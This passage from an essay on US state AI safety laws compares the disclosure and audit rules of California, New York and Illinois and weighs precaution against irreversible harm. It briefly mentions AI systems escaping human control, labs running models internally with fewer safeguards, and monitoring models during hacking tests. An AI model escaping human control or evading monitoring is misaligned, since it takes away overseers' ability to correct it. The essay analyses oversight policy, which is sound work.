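The states will also receive confidential summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models that labs use internally. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, points out that labs often run more advanced models internally than they offer to the public, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Regulators may therefore learn much more than outsiders about internal use, the stage at which the 2026 break-ins happened. New York's new AI office could make some of this public, because it can require further publications after a critical incident, according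 to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The audits required by Illinois's AI safety law will provide the most useful public evidence about AI labs' priorities. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the governor signed the law on 6 July 2026 and that large developers must have an independent audit every year from January 2028. According to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, the auditor must see the unredacted versions of published documents and report whether the developer substantially complied with its own safety rules. Carahsoft, a supplier of technology to governments, says in its summary of the law that a redacted version of the audit must be public within 30 days.

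| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| New public evidence | Safety rules, reasons for changes, risk summaries | Much the same as California | Redacted audits from 2028 |

An audit of this kind looks for broken written commitments, the most informative evidence in the ranking. But the lab writes those commitments itself. The Future of Life Institute found that they seldom contain numerical thresholds and that OpenAI's leaders can override its safety advisory group. A lab could therefore pass its audit because its rules are weak, and penalties for breaking strict rules give it a reason to loosen them. California's requirement to explain changes should at least let outsiders see when a lab does this.

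Auditors may also become less alert on repeat visits, as inspectors of medical device factories seem to. The Illinois law lets labs choose their own auditors, so it will matter whether labs keep the same ones.

Federal rules might eventually replace some of the state reports. In October 2026, a White House task force asked one of its members to set up ways of reporting AI incidents, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). California and New York can both accept reports made under a federal standard at least as strict as their own.

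### When the harm could be irreversible

Weighing evidence this carefully may seem hard to justify when the harm could be permanent. A carmaker can recall a car, and researchers can learn from the accidents that led to the recall. If an AI system permanently escaped human control, there might be no second product to compare it with. Several of the index's reviewers described Anthropic and OpenAI as "risking an irreversible loss of control" by racing to build AI that improves itself. Someone who takes that danger seriously could reasonably want to act on a warning sign that is usually wrong, just as people leave a building when a fire alarm sounds.

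This is a good argument for precaution. Let p be the probability that a lab is heading for a disaster, L the loss that a safeguard would then prevent, and C the cost of the safeguard. The safeguard is worthwhile if

p × L > C

If the loss is 1,000 times the cost, the safeguard is worthwhile whenever p is above 0.1 percent, so nobody needs strong evidence against the lab to justify it. The FDA similarly requires trials of every new drug without waiting for signs that its maker is careless.

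But the size of the loss doesn't make an incident better evidence. If p is 2 percent before an incident with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, it rises to about 3 percent. The safeguard goes from being worth 20 times its cost to 30 times, so the incident doesn't change the decision. If the lab disclosed the incident voluntarily and the ratio was 0.67, p would fall to about 1.3 percent and the safeguard would still be worthwhile. With stakes this high, the case for precaution comes mostly from the possible loss and would be nearly as strong without the incident.

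The strength of the evidence matters more when a precaution applies to only one lab. With the invented figures, 60 percent of disclosed incidents come from careful labs, so a government that punished labs for disclosing incidents would usually punish careful ones. It would also discourage other labs from disclosing theirs. Stopping a careful lab could make matters worse if a careless rival took its place, and that harm might be irreversible too.

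A safeguard that applies to every lab avoids much of this problem and does less to change who is ahead in the race. A rule requiring every lab to monitor its models during hacking tests would have covered OpenAI in July 2026 without anyone having to work out beforehand which lab was careless.
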